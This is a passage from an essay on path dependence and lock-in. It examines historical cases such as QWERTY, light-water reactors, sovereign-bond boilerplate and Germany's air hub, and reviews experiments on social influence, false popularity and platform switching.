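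Switching back would not have been worth the cost either. A household with a VHS recorder would have needed a new machine and new tapes to move to Betamax, and would have found fewer films to rent. The picture would probably have been no better. The lock-in ended when the DVD replaced cassettes. The firms behind the DVD agreed on a common format before they started selling it, which avoided a repeat of the contest.

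### What one history can show

In both cases, the outcome lasted, and the people involved had reasons to choose what others had chosen. It is much harder to say what would have happened if some early event had gone differently. David wrote in 1985 that a single story could only illustrate the idea, not show how much of the world works that way.

QWERTY's success is weak evidence that it won on merit, because history ran only once. Suppose a sceptic of path dependence thinks QWERTY's merits would make it win 95 per cent of reruns of history, while a believer in accidents thinks it would win only half. Someone who starts out finding both views equally likely, and then learns that QWERTY won, should raise their estimate of the sceptic's chance of being right from 50 to about 66 per cent. If ten independent reruns had all ended with QWERTY, the evidence would favour the sceptic by about 600 to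 one.

Other countries' keyboards provide little independent evidence. French, German and Italian typists all ended up with close relatives of QWERTY, but those layouts descend from the same American machines, so they are more like later draws from one urn than first draws from separate urns.

Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, cites an experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which people repeatedly chose between two competing platforms. In 60 runs, they never got stuck on the inferior one, even when it had a substantial head start. If the runs were independent, the inferior platform would be unlikely to win more than about 5 per cent of the time under the same conditions. This is good evidence that a head start alone need not trap people. But unlike typists, the participants did not have to give up a skill that had taken them months to learn, so the result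 is better evidence about choosing between two new products than about leaving an established one.

A historian can still learn more from a single case than which standard won, by checking whether each step of an explanation happened at the right time. Video rental shops arrived too late to have caused VHS's first lead, however plausible that explanation looked in Arthur's thought experiment. Figures on where typists trained in the 1890s could rule out David's account in the same way. Such checks can eliminate explanations, but they rarely show how probable the actual outcome was, and a claim that a small nudge would have changed the outcome depends on that probability.

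### How the cases were selected

The two cases are also an unrepresentative sample. *Ideas that might not matter* (2012), a post on the blog Club Troppo, complains that most discussions of inefficient path dependence stop at the same two examples, and finds neither convincing. Standards attract this attention when they have lasted a long time and have a famous rival that many people think was better. People rarely write about contests that the better option won easily, or about standards that were soon abandoned.

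Suppose the worse option won 20 of 200 contests between standards. If writers cover half of those upsets but only one in twenty of the other 180 contests, they will describe 10 upsets and 9 ordinary victories. A reader would conclude that the worse option wins about half the time, when the true figure is one in ten. The same selection also makes mistakes about quality more likely, because a losing product with loyal admirers, or with an inventor who has a patent to promote, is more likely to gain a reputation for superiority whether or not it deserves one.

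Selection can also hide real lock-ins. A technology that lost before anybody developed it leaves no speed tests or admirers. The Club Troppo post makes the related point that there may be countless better paths that nobody can recognise. The known cases therefore can't establish how common harmful lock-in is, and a low count of proven examples doesn't show that it is rare.

A case's fame is also a poor guide to its strength. Puffert describes how British railways used small, old-fashioned coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century. The economic historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent on the investment. Another historian, Va Nee Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as a cheap way to make small deliveries, but Scott found that such deliveries benefited few coal users.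 Collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulations protected them, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. Change came only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

Here the better option was already known, and the estimated gain was much larger than any credible estimate for a better keyboard. But Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the ownership and the regulations earlier, so the case does not quite prove that the delay was a remediable error. The problem also began with private ownership of wagons, which had suited both the railways and the collieries in the mid-nineteenth century, rather than with a small accident. The rules that protected private ownership outlasted the conditions that had made it sensible.

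## Early pushes from officials, lawyers and historical shocks

Historians still disagree about which event, if any, put QWERTY ahead of its rivals. For some other contests, they can date the early push and name the people behind it. Some concerned contracts or political arrangements. In others, a war drove people from a place for reasons unrelated to its lasting merits, so these cases are about as close to experiments as historical evidence gets.

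### A reactor for submarines

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the 1950s, when civilian nuclear power began, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade publication NEI Magazine.

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early and put great effort into developing them. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, and a compact light-water design powered the *Nautilus* when it went to sea in 1955. When the US government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it gave the job to Rickover's group, which adapted a reactor it had been designing for an aircraft carrier. The station opened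 at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957. The government then offered European buyers loans and fuel guarantees. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete stations at fixed prices that turned out to be well below cost.

According to a history by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, light water reactors dominated the world market by the end of 1975. Only Canada's heavy-water reactor survived as a possible competitor. Britain and France had spent 15 years promoting a gas-cooled design that used graphite to slow the neutrons. The French sold the last such station to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered one.

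The Navy, the government and the manufacturers supported light water for well over a decade, so the push towards it was large and persistent. The Navy chose light water because it suited the cramped hull of a submarine, which had little to do with producing cheap electricity on land. That choice nevertheless gave light water a long lead in the market for power stations.

It is less clear that the world ended up with a worse reactor. Cowan says light water has a reputation for being inferior, but a fair test would compare the technologies at the same stage of development, and nobody built the rivals in comparable numbers. The rivals' record is mixed. Canada's reactors worked well and did not need enriched uranium. Britain ordered its first advanced gas-cooled station in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983.

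Another reason for doubt is that a better technology's late start may cost little to overcome. Suppose the first light-water reactor costs 100 units, the first reactor of a rival type costs 80, and each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by 10 per cent. The sixteenth light-water reactor then costs about 66, so a buyer who compares 66 with 80 will choose light water even though the rival is the better technology. But if light water stayed at 66, the rival would become cheaper with its fourth reactor. Its first three would together cost about 23 units more than three light-water reactors, roughly a third of the price of one reactor.

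A government could easily pay that, and Britain and France supported their gas-graphite design for much longer than it would have taken. The design's failure suggests that it did not have a 20 per cent advantage, but is weaker evidence about designs that never had such a sponsor. The calculation also assumes that reactors get cheaper with experience, whereas American ones became more expensive as the industry built more of them.

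### Why lawyers copy clauses

A contract clause can also become a standard. Kahan and Klausner (1997), in *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)*, analyse how learning and network effects influence which terms companies use. Lawyers already know how to draft a common clause, and courts may have settled some of the arguments about it. Anyone who signs it also benefits from later rulings on the same words in other people's contracts.

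These advantages can keep a bad clause in use. Suppose a government wants to borrow $1 billion for ten years, and its lawyers suspect that a standard clause is defective. They estimate a one in a thousand chance that the defect will cause a dispute costing $500 million, which is an expected loss of $500,000. But investors want an extra 0.02 per cent in annual interest if the bond contains unfamiliar wording, so correcting the clause would cost $2 million over the ten years. The government keeps the defective clause. If every government corrected it, the new wording would soon be familiar, and each would avoid the expected loss.

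*The Strategy of Boilerplate* gives examples of contract terms that lasted although many people thought them inefficient. One required every holder of a government's bonds to agree before the government could change the payment terms, so a single investor could block a deal that everyone else wanted.

### The clause that few lawyers could explain

The best-documented example is the pari passu ("on equal footing") clause in government bonds, in which the government promises that the bond will rank equally with its other debts. This promise makes sense for a company, because a court may one day divide the company's remaining assets among its creditors. No court does this for a country, so it is much less obvious what a government is promising.

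In 2000 a court in Brussels accepted a hedge fund's alarming reading of the clause. The fund had refused to join Peru's debt restructuring, and it argued that the clause barred Peru from paying the other creditors unless it paid the fund too. Peru then settled.

Gulati and Scott's *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* draws on more than a thousand government debt contracts and more than two hundred interviews. The great majority of the contracts issued after the ruling made virtually no attempt to clarify the clause, although in theory lawyers should have rewritten it to protect their clients. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports that most of the lawyers who designed and drafted these contracts could not coherently explain the clause's origin, purpose or meaning. *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, by Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, describes how lawyers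 often account for such terms with myths about where they came from.

*A Story of Sticky Boilerplate Begins in Brussels*, the first chapter of Gulati and Scott's book, opens with a lawyer describing how a firm produces these contracts. A junior lawyer enters a few details into a computer program, such as the type of borrower and which side the firm represents, and the program generates a standard contract. The job takes three and a half minutes. The lawyer adds that a firm that wants to stay competitive can't give minor details much attention.

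Gulati and Scott mainly blame the business model of large law firms, which need a high volume of deals and so have little time to redraft. *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2020) discusses a similar explanation, that the lawyers and investment bankers who handle these deals are short-sighted. By contrast, Kahan and Klausner's theory gives lawyers a good reason to keep a common clause. But people who can't say what a clause means probably haven't weighed the benefits of keeping it. The interviews suggest that much of the copying was habit.

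Habit can still produce increasing returns of a kind. Each new contract adds to the stock of examples that lawyers copy, much as each draw adds a ball to a Pólya urn. The clause can spread this way even if it benefits no one.

### How the clause changed

The wording changed only after a much more expensive ruling. In a case that began to go against Argentina in 2011, a New York court held that the clause obliged the country to pay the investors who had rejected its restructuring whenever it paid those who had accepted. Choi et al. (2017), in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*, say that the court arguably misread the clause and that the ruling put a market worth trillions of dollars at risk. Even so, meaningful revisions did not begin to appear until late 2014, and in the meantime governments issued trillions of dollars' worth of bonds with the uncorrected clause.

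The revisions came after the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a model clause in August 2014. Under this clause, a government that pays some creditors has no duty to pay the others in proportion. The International Monetary Fund endorsed the reform that October, and Mexico issued bonds with revised wording in November. A government that made the change no longer had to persuade investors to accept experimental wording from its own lawyers.

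An earlier reform of government bonds also needed a shock and some organised support. It replaced the rule that every bondholder must agree to new payment terms with collective action clauses, which let a large majority decide for all. In *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts*, Gulati and Stephen Choi studied bonds from 1995 to early 2004. They found evidence that standardisation can lead borrowers and lenders to adopt terms they do not necessarily prefer, and that the standard changed after a shock to how people interpreted it. Officials called the reform a triumph of market forces. But for *Public Symbol in Private Contract*, Gelpern and Gulati interviewed more than 100 investors, lawyers, economists and officials, few of whom privately described it as an effective response to financial crises. Public support for a new standard may therefore help it spread even when the people who adopt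 it doubt its merits.

The pari passu clause is the closest precedent for a shared adviser setting the design of an institution. Law firms gave the same wording to one borrower after another, so its flaw recurred across contracts instead of averaging out. The case can't establish that a small early push selected the clause, because its origins are obscure and nobody knows which alternatives it displaced. It is much better evidence that copying can preserve a design after people have forgotten the reasons for it.

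According to Drahozal (2024), *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes*, trade associations and companies that sell contract forms are more likely than law firms to be non-profit and to write terms for a whole industry. An AI drafting assistant that many firms used would have a similar reach. It could spread a bad clause further than any one firm's program, but its developer could also correct the clause everywhere at once. Someone would still have to decide to correct it, and bond lawyers had known about the problem with pari passu for fourteen years before the standard wording changed.

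### Do political institutions have increasing returns?

Pierson argues that path dependence may be especially strong in politics because a citizen who dislikes an electoral system or a tax code cannot order a different one, whereas borrowers could have asked their lawyers for a better clause. He builds on Douglass North's work on why poor countries do not simply copy the institutions of rich ones.

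North answers that institutions support each other. For example, banks depend on courts to enforce loans, courts depend on trained lawyers, and law schools train people for the courts that exist. Replacing just one of these might achieve little. People also acquire the skills their institutions reward, including harmful ones. As North puts it, if a country's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates. As with charging points and electric cars, the institutions together may have strong increasing returns even if no single one does.

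Pierson adds that political action often works only if enough other people take part. Someone deciding whether to join a new party has to guess whether others will join, and a party that comes second may get very little. This favours organisations that already exist.

As evidence, Pierson cites the political scientist Theda Skocpol's study of 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (or 0.5 per cent, for groups open to only one sex). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least fifty years. This doesn't establish increasing returns, because about 19 of the 40 would also have lasted fifty years if every group had the same 1.5 per cent chance each year of falling below the threshold. Increasing returns would normally make a group less likely to fall below it as the group grew, and testing for that would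 require membership figures for each group over time.

People's understanding of politics can also reinforce itself. Voters seldom get clear feedback on whether a policy worked, and they tend to accept evidence that fits their beliefs and ignore the rest. A mistaken explanation of why a policy failed may then last a long time, particularly if voters also hear it from their friends and newspapers.

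Other institutions last because their designers made them hard to change. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Pierson cites, points out that politicians expect their opponents to take office eventually, so they sometimes create agencies that even their creators cannot control. Suppose a parliament with 100 members can pass a constitutional rule with 51 votes but needs 67 to repeal it. One member's vote could decide whether the rule passes, but repealing it would then require 18 of its 51 supporters to switch sides. That one vote would have a lasting effect even if the rule never became more useful to anyone.

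### Power as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation for why institutions last is that powerful people benefit from them and prevent change. Pierson accepts that power matters and treats it as another kind of positive feedback. A group that gains a little authority can rewrite the rules in its own favour, which gives it more authority. Its opponents may eventually stop challenging it because they expect to lose, and an observer might mistake their silence for consent.

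This is a convincing account of how a small political advantage can grow, but it does not describe increasing returns to adoption. If a new constitution becomes more useful as judges and businesses learn to work with it, most people have a reason to keep it. If it lasts because one party controls the courts, many people would abandon it at once if they could. When its defenders lose office, an institution that depends on their power should soon be in danger, while one that most people have built their lives around should survive.

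Many institutions last both because people or rules protect them and because there is little reason to change before others do. Private owners and protective regulations delayed the modernisation of Britain's small coal wagons, but a railway also had little reason to change until most of the old wagons had gone. Nationalisation removed both obstacles, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

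A recommendation that reaches thousands of adopters can build up a lead for one standard if they choose freely. If a few officials decide instead, advice to the public may achieve nothing, but one recommendation to the right minister could determine the choice.

Pierson admits that path-dependent explanations of politics are hard to test, because there are usually many possible causes and few cases. Testing is easier when there are many cases, as with interest groups, or when an explanation implies intermediate steps that researchers can check. Pierson also argues that path-dependent institutions keep changing within limits, and that larger changes become possible when something disrupts the feedback that kept an institution in place.

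### Germany's air hub leaves Berlin

The economist Paul Krugman thought path dependence was more obvious in the location of industry than anywhere else in economics. It is also easier to test there, because wars and borders sometimes make a place more or less attractive for reasons unrelated to its long-run merits.

In *History and Industry Location* (2007, published as a journal article in 2011), Redding, Sturm and Wolf studied how the division of Germany affected its airports. Before the Second World War, Berlin was the country's air hub, where passengers changed planes. After the war, West Berlin was surrounded by East Germany, about 200 kilometres from the West German border, and planes from the West could reach it only along a few air corridors. Reunification in 1990 removed these disadvantages. If geography alone determined the hub's location, it should have moved back to Berlin.

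| Share of air passengers | Berlin | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|
| 1937 (all Germany) | 30.8% | 9.5% |
| 1988 (West Germany) | 8.4% | 36.5% |

The hub stayed in Frankfurt. Between 1990 and 2002, when the data end, Berlin's share fell slightly and Frankfurt's rose a little. Redding and colleagues found that the trend in Berlin's share worsened by 2.7 percentage points a year after division, while Frankfurt's improved by 0.4. Neither trend changed significantly after reunification.

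Division explains why Berlin lost the hub, but not why Frankfurt got it. In the 1930s Frankfurt, Munich, Hamburg and Cologne each had about 10 per cent of the traffic. Redding and colleagues think Frankfurt most likely became the hub because the US military chose it in 1948 as the European terminal of its air transport service. Frankfurt then became the main airport for the airlift that supplied West Berlin during the Soviet blockade, and it gained a second runway. This looks much more like the small events in Arthur's model, because a military decision favoured one of four similar airports just as the leading position became vacant.

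The main alternative explanation is that Frankfurt had become the better place for a hub by 1990. Redding and colleagues present evidence against this. In the 15 other western European countries they examined, the largest airport of 1937 was still the largest in 2002, and it was always in the largest city. Germany was the exception on both counts. Frankfurt's more central position makes little difference to long flights, since its average distance to the destinations in the study was 3,818 kilometres, against 3,838 for Berlin.

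Most of Frankfurt's passengers were not local either. The city led in passenger numbers because it was the hub. Nearly 24 million passengers departed from its airport in 2002, but about half were only changing planes. The number who had started their journey within 50 kilometres of the airport was 4.55 million, fewer than Berlin's 5.07 million.

Moving the hub would also have been expensive. Redding and colleagues assume that an airport earns 10 euros per passenger. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a location that attracted 2.5 million more passengers a year would then be worth about 0.86 billion euros more. By comparison, the terminals planned for Berlin's new airport were due to cost about 2 billion euros and were at most a third of the size needed to replace Frankfurt.

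These estimates are rough, but they support the conclusion that either city could have kept the hub once it was there. Frankfurt has also remained Germany's busiest airport since Berlin's new airport opened in 2020, which fits this conclusion. However, the study covers only one hub in one country, and the shock that moved the hub lasted more than forty years.

### Japan's cities recover

A more violent shock had a much smaller lasting effect in Japan. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, and in some cities up to half of the inhabitants died or fled. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), used the bombing to compare three theories of why cities differ in size.

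The theories make different predictions about a city that loses a fifth of its population while a similar city loses none. If cities grow at random, the damaged city has no tendency to recover, and it should stay about a fifth smaller. If increasing returns dominate, it may fall further behind, because people and firms prefer the larger city. If size depends on lasting advantages such as a good harbour or flat land, the damaged city should grow faster than the other until it catches up.

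Redding and colleagues report that the bombed cities returned to their pre-war growth paths in less than 20 years. Davis and Weinstein also studied how Japan's population has been distributed across regions since the Stone Age. They concluded that lasting local advantages determine which regions are crowded, while increasing returns help determine how much more crowded those regions are than the rest. In the 2001 version of their paper, they inferred that even large temporary shocks have no long-run effect on city size.

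Several later studies had similar results. Davis and Weinstein found that particular industries in Japan also returned to their old locations. Other researchers found that West German cities recovered quickly from wartime destruction and that heavy bombing in Vietnam had no apparent permanent effect on where people lived. But two studies by Maarten Bosker and colleagues found some evidence that World War II permanently changed the relative sizes of West German cities.

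### Why one shock lasted and the other faded

The economic model behind the airport study helps explain the difference. Suppose a hub is worth 10 units in Berlin and 9 in Frankfurt, and building one has an unrecoverable cost of 3 units. Germany's division temporarily reduces the value of a Berlin hub to 5.

| | Value in Berlin | Value in Frankfurt | Where the hub is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before division | 10 | 9 | Berlin |
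| During division | 5 | 9 | Moves to Frankfurt, for a gain of 4 |
| After reunification | 10 | 9 | Stays in Frankfurt, because returning would gain only 1 |

The shock has to be large enough to justify moving the hub, and once it is reversed, the two cities must be close enough in value that moving back isn't worth the cost. The hub would never have left Berlin if division had reduced the city's value only to 7, and it would have returned after reunification if building a hub had cost half a unit.

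Suppose Berlin loses its hub to a bomb instead of to division. The owner has to spend 3 units wherever it rebuilds, so it chooses Berlin, where the hub is worth more. The bomb has destroyed the investment that would have discouraged a move, so the owner can pick the best location again. This may be why cities can recover from devastation even though Berlin did not regain its air hub after four decades of division.

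Redding and colleagues point out that Japan's cities also had surviving roads and buildings, which can give people an obvious place to rebuild, and property rights, which encourage owners to return to their land. Expectations probably mattered as well. A bombing campaign ends with the war, but in the 1980s fewer than one in ten West Germans expected reunification in their lifetime, so airlines had good reason to build up their networks elsewhere.

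The effect of a temporary push is thus more likely to last if people make expensive commitments to the option it promotes while the push is in force. A longer push gives them more time to do so. Bad advice that leads a thousand offices to try a free program for a week may have no lasting effect, but it could if the offices retrain their staff and convert their files before anyone corrects it.

### Sweden changes sides

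A government can sometimes end a lock-in by ordering everyone to switch at once, as Sweden did in 1967 when it moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right. People in neighbouring Norway and Finland already drove on the right, and most cars in Sweden had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Swedes had kept driving on the left because no driver could safely change sides alone.

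In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of Swedish voters opposed switching to driving on the right. Parliament nevertheless approved the switch in 1963, and officials spent the next four years preparing for it. Early on Sunday, 3 September 1967, drivers who were still on the road stopped, moved to the right-hand side and set off again. The law set the same moment for everyone, so no driver had to switch before the others.

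The change cost roughly 600 million kronor, or about 80 kronor per inhabitant. Workers moved road signs and rebuilt junctions, bus companies needed vehicles with doors on the other side, and Stockholm gave up its inner-city trams. The number of cars had roughly tripled since the referendum, so the delay probably made the change more expensive. Despite widespread fears of a surge, accidents fell at first, presumably because everyone was driving more carefully. They returned to their usual level within about two years.

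Sweden's government could order every driver to switch to the right at once, which no adviser could have done. Even if a recommendation had persuaded 90 per cent of drivers, the other 10 per cent would have made the roads lethal. The same authority allowed parliament to overrule most voters. If parliament had judged wrongly, the whole country would have switched to the worse option.

Pierson cites Britain's adoption of the metric system as another case of a government coordinating a change that might never have happened through the market, but warns against expecting this often. People lost fairly little by switching, and the main problem was getting everyone to switch at the same time. When each person would lose a great deal, setting a date doesn't remove the loss, and governments are much less likely to attempt the change. Even the metric change is incomplete, since British road signs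 still give distances in miles.

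## Controlled experiments on early popularity and advice

Germany's division and Sweden's switch to driving on the right each happened only once, so nobody can say how often the same starting conditions would have led to the same result. Experimenters can repeat the same starting conditions and compare the results.

The best-known experiment of this kind is Salganik, Dodds and Watts's *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Its 14,341 participants, most of them users of a site for teenagers, visited a website where they could listen to 48 pop songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The site randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started at zero and included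 only its own members' downloads, so the experiment produced eight histories of the same market. The researchers measured a song's quality, meaning how much this audience liked it, by its share of downloads among participants who saw no counts.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each person. In the second, people who saw the download counts also saw the songs in a single column, ranked by downloads. In both versions, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's market share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list.

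The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a 2007 *New York Times Magazine* article, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro. The song ranked 26th of the 48 for quality, but it finished first in one world and 40th in another.

This experiment provides much better evidence than any historical case does that early chance can affect which option wins, but it gives only a rough idea of how often. Each world counts as one observation, however many people take part in it. If a song came first in four of eight worlds, its true chance of coming first could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent. A song also doesn't become more useful when other people download it, so the only feedback came from what people learned about each other's tastes from the download counts. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far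 stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and media coverage.

### Does false popularity last?

Salganik and Watts (2008) used a similar website, with 12,207 participants, to test what happens when the counts are wrong. After a start-up period, they reversed the ranking in two worlds, giving the most popular song the lowest count, the least popular song the highest, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity partly became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. People in these worlds also downloaded fewer songs overall.

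The sociologist van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same data. In 20 of the 24 pairs of songs whose counts were swapped, the worse song received the better one's count, and in all 20 its advantage then shrank. Even the song that fell from first place to last again got more downloads than its replacement among the second half of participants, 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other. The two conclusions are compatible because false popularity brought the worse songs extra downloads, but too few to keep their lead from shrinking. The experiment ended too early to show whether all the better songs would have overtaken them.

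Van de Rijt also split the downloads in the 2006 experiments into earlier and later halves and measured how closely each half's ranking correlated with the ranking by quality, where 1 is a perfect match. Because small samples never match perfectly, he also calculated the correlation expected if people had ignored the counts. The table gives averages across the eight worlds.

| | First half | Second half | Second half if people had ignored the counts |
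|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Songs ranked by downloads | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

He concludes that the correction was close to complete. This seems right for the songs in random order, but in the ranked lists the correction was still some way from complete. In one ranked world the match got worse, and the song that led all seven other worlds never took the lead there.

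He attributes the improvement to the counts. The first participants had 48 unknown songs and no guide, so many missed the best ones. Later participants could start with songs that others had found worth downloading.

Van de Rijt's test for a lasting mistake is the same as the condition in the urn models. A worse option can keep its lead only if the next person picks it with a probability at least as high as its current share. Several older experiments measured both the probability and the share.

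| Experiment | Earlier choices that favoured A | Later choices of A |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the length of a line | 100% | 37% |
| The same, with one correct answer among the earlier ones | 88% | 9% |
| Guessing which urn a ball came from | 90% | 77% |
| Signing a petition | 99% | 52% |
| Rating two glasses of the same wine | 100% | 66% |

The first two rows come from Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which actors gave an obviously wrong answer before the participant spoke. Even a unanimous group persuaded only 37 per cent, too few to sustain the error, although people often cite the experiments as proof of conformity. For the petitions, Helen Margetts and colleagues found that showing more than a million signatures instead of fewer than 100 raised the proportion willing to sign from 62 to 67 per cent. In all five rows, A's later share is below its earlier one. If the two options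 are equally good, as with the wine, a response this weak moves the market back towards an even split.

None of these experiments ran long enough to show where the choices would settle, so van de Rijt ran a longer one. In it, 5,068 participants answered seven questions, such as which of two film stars should be president and which of two environmental measures was better. When participants saw no counts of earlier choices, between 31 and 41 per cent chose option A. In the main condition, the display started with false counts that gave A about 93 per cent of earlier choices. The first 100 people chose A roughly half the time, and later people chose it less often. B ended with the majority on all seven questions.

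False popularity was corrected in all seven runs, but so few runs can't rule out that it would last about a third of the time. The correction was also slow. Suppose A starts with 120 false votes to B's 9, the first hundred people split evenly, and later people choose A 40 per cent of the time. B then takes the lead only after about 650 people, so if there were only 500 customers in total, A would lead throughout. Van de Rijt acknowledges that someone who controls popularity figures could profit in the meantime, but he doubts that anyone could permanently change public opinion just by broadcasting an early position.

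### When people never see the alternative

In another condition, van de Rijt limited which options people could see. The program picked two earlier participants at random for each new place in the sequence. If one had chosen A and the other B, a new participant saw both options and chose between them. If both had made the same choice, the program automatically filled the place with that choice.

Let x be A's present share and g the probability that someone who sees both options picks A. The next choice is then A with probability

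f(x) = x² + 2x(1 − x)g

Subtracting x gives

f(x) − x = x(1 − x)(2g − 1)

A's share therefore tends to grow when g is above one half and fall when it is below. When A has 93 per cent of earlier choices, only 13 per cent of new choices involve both options. B's supporters then have few chances to correct the false lead, so A stays ahead in the displayed counts.

On five questions, g stayed below one half. On the environmental question it was 55 per cent, although only 31 per cent of people chose A when they saw no counts. On the presidential question it was 54 per cent. Van de Rijt treats both as cases of lock-in, but with 550 participants, 54 per cent could easily differ from one half by chance, so the environmental question is the better evidence. An adviser that mentions only the most popular option could similarly restrict people's choices, even if they would readily choose another option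 when they saw it.

### Early votes and donations on real websites

For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor added a single false vote to randomly chosen comments on a live news site. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. An initial positive vote made further positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised a comment's final score by 25 per cent on average.

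Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed the negative vote while others voted against it, and that the two responses cancelled out in the long run. The researchers concluded that at least part of the positive vote's effect came from people changing their opinions. They had observed the same users many times and found little evidence that the false vote had merely attracted more people who vote positively about everything.

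A year later, van de Rijt and three colleagues tested the effects of small gifts on four websites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes the experiments in detail.

| Site | Sample | Gift to a random group | Result without the gift | Result with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | 200 new projects | A small donation | 39% attracted another donor | 70% |
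| Epinions (product reviews) | 305 new reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 later positive ratings | 14.9 |
| Wikipedia | 521 very active editors | An award | Fewer further awards after a month | More |
| Change.org (petitions) | 200 new petitions | Twelve signatures | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The petition study may have been too small to detect an effect. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues repeated it with 400 petitions in *Success breeds success in collective political behavior* (2016) and found that petitions that started with more signatures gained more, but the effect was small.

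Larger gifts did not increase later support proportionally. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32 per cent of projects with no gift attracted another donor, compared with 74 per cent of those given one donation and 87 per cent of those given four. Van de Rijt later reported that projects given four donations received 8.16 times as many further donations as projects given none, but only 1.91 times as many as projects given one. The first donation therefore multiplied the number of later donations by about 4.3, and the next three together multiplied it by less than 2.

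This is a weaker response than a Pólya urn would produce. If each donation had added equally to a project's appeal, and the first had multiplied later giving by 4.3, four donations would have led to about 3.3 times as much later giving as one. The gap between one donation and four was also small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps a project with no donors looks suspicious, and a single donor is enough to remove the suspicion.

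*Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (2025) nevertheless cites the four-site study in support of urn-like models, because the gifts raised recipients' success by a factor that stayed mostly stable over time. A first gift can have this lasting effect even if further gifts add little. An early push may therefore matter most for an option that nobody has chosen yet, and much less for one that already has a few users.

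The donations also changed less than these figures suggest, because they did not change how many projects reached their funding goal. Kickstarter collects pledges only if a project reaches its goal, so the donations made projects more popular without changing how many received any money. The sites also let many projects, reviews and petitions succeed at once, whereas a standard usually displaces its rivals. Watts warns that these systems are simple compared with careers or financial markets (quoted in Yong, 2014, *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*).

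### Leaving an inferior platform

Van de Rijt excludes technologies with increasing returns from his argument, because leaving the majority then puts a person at a real disadvantage. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009), the experiment Klein cites against lock-in, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan included such a disadvantage by making a player's earnings on a platform depend on who else had chosen it. Even so, no group got stuck on the worse platform.

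In a related experiment, *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found that all players moved to the platform that was clearly more efficient, even where theory allowed both to survive. Players also converged on one platform when the two were identical. The groups had four or eight players, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*. Popularity therefore concentrated these small markets without leading players to the less efficient platform.

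Small groups may escape a bad platform much more easily than large markets. Suppose a platform pays each player 3 units multiplied by the share of the other players who use it, and the better platform, B, pays an extra 2 units. If everyone uses A, each player earns 3 units a round. One player who tries B earns only 2. In a group of four, the other players then see that A pays them 2 units while B would pay 3, so they switch, and soon all four earn 5 units a round.

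In a market of 1,000 players, one player's switch to B changes almost nothing, and A remains the better choice until at least 167 others have switched. If every player has a 5 per cent chance each round of trying B out of curiosity, someone in the group of four will try it about every five rounds on average. In the large market, about 50 players will try it in a typical round, and the chance of 167 doing so at once is practically zero.

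The players also knew what each platform paid, whereas buyers in a large market often have only a vague idea of what the alternative would be worth.

### Advice that everyone hears

A group that can't find the better option by experimenting might still reach it through advice. Economists often study this with the minimum-effort game. Each member of a group picks a number from 1 to 7, and everyone's pay rises with the lowest number picked. Higher numbers cost more to pick, so picking one pays off only if everyone else does too. In the standard version, each player earns $1.30 if all pick 7 and $0.70 if all pick 1. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns $0.10. When John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested the game in 1990, the lowest number in large groups soon fell to 1.

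The arithmetic explains why good intentions are not enough. Suppose a group has eight members, and each of the other seven will pick 7 with probability p and otherwise pick 1. Picking 7 then pays more than picking 1 on average if

0.10 + 1.20p⁷ > 0.70

which requires p to be above about 91 per cent. With only one other player, 50 per cent would be enough. A member of a large group can be fairly confident in every other member and still do better by playing safe.

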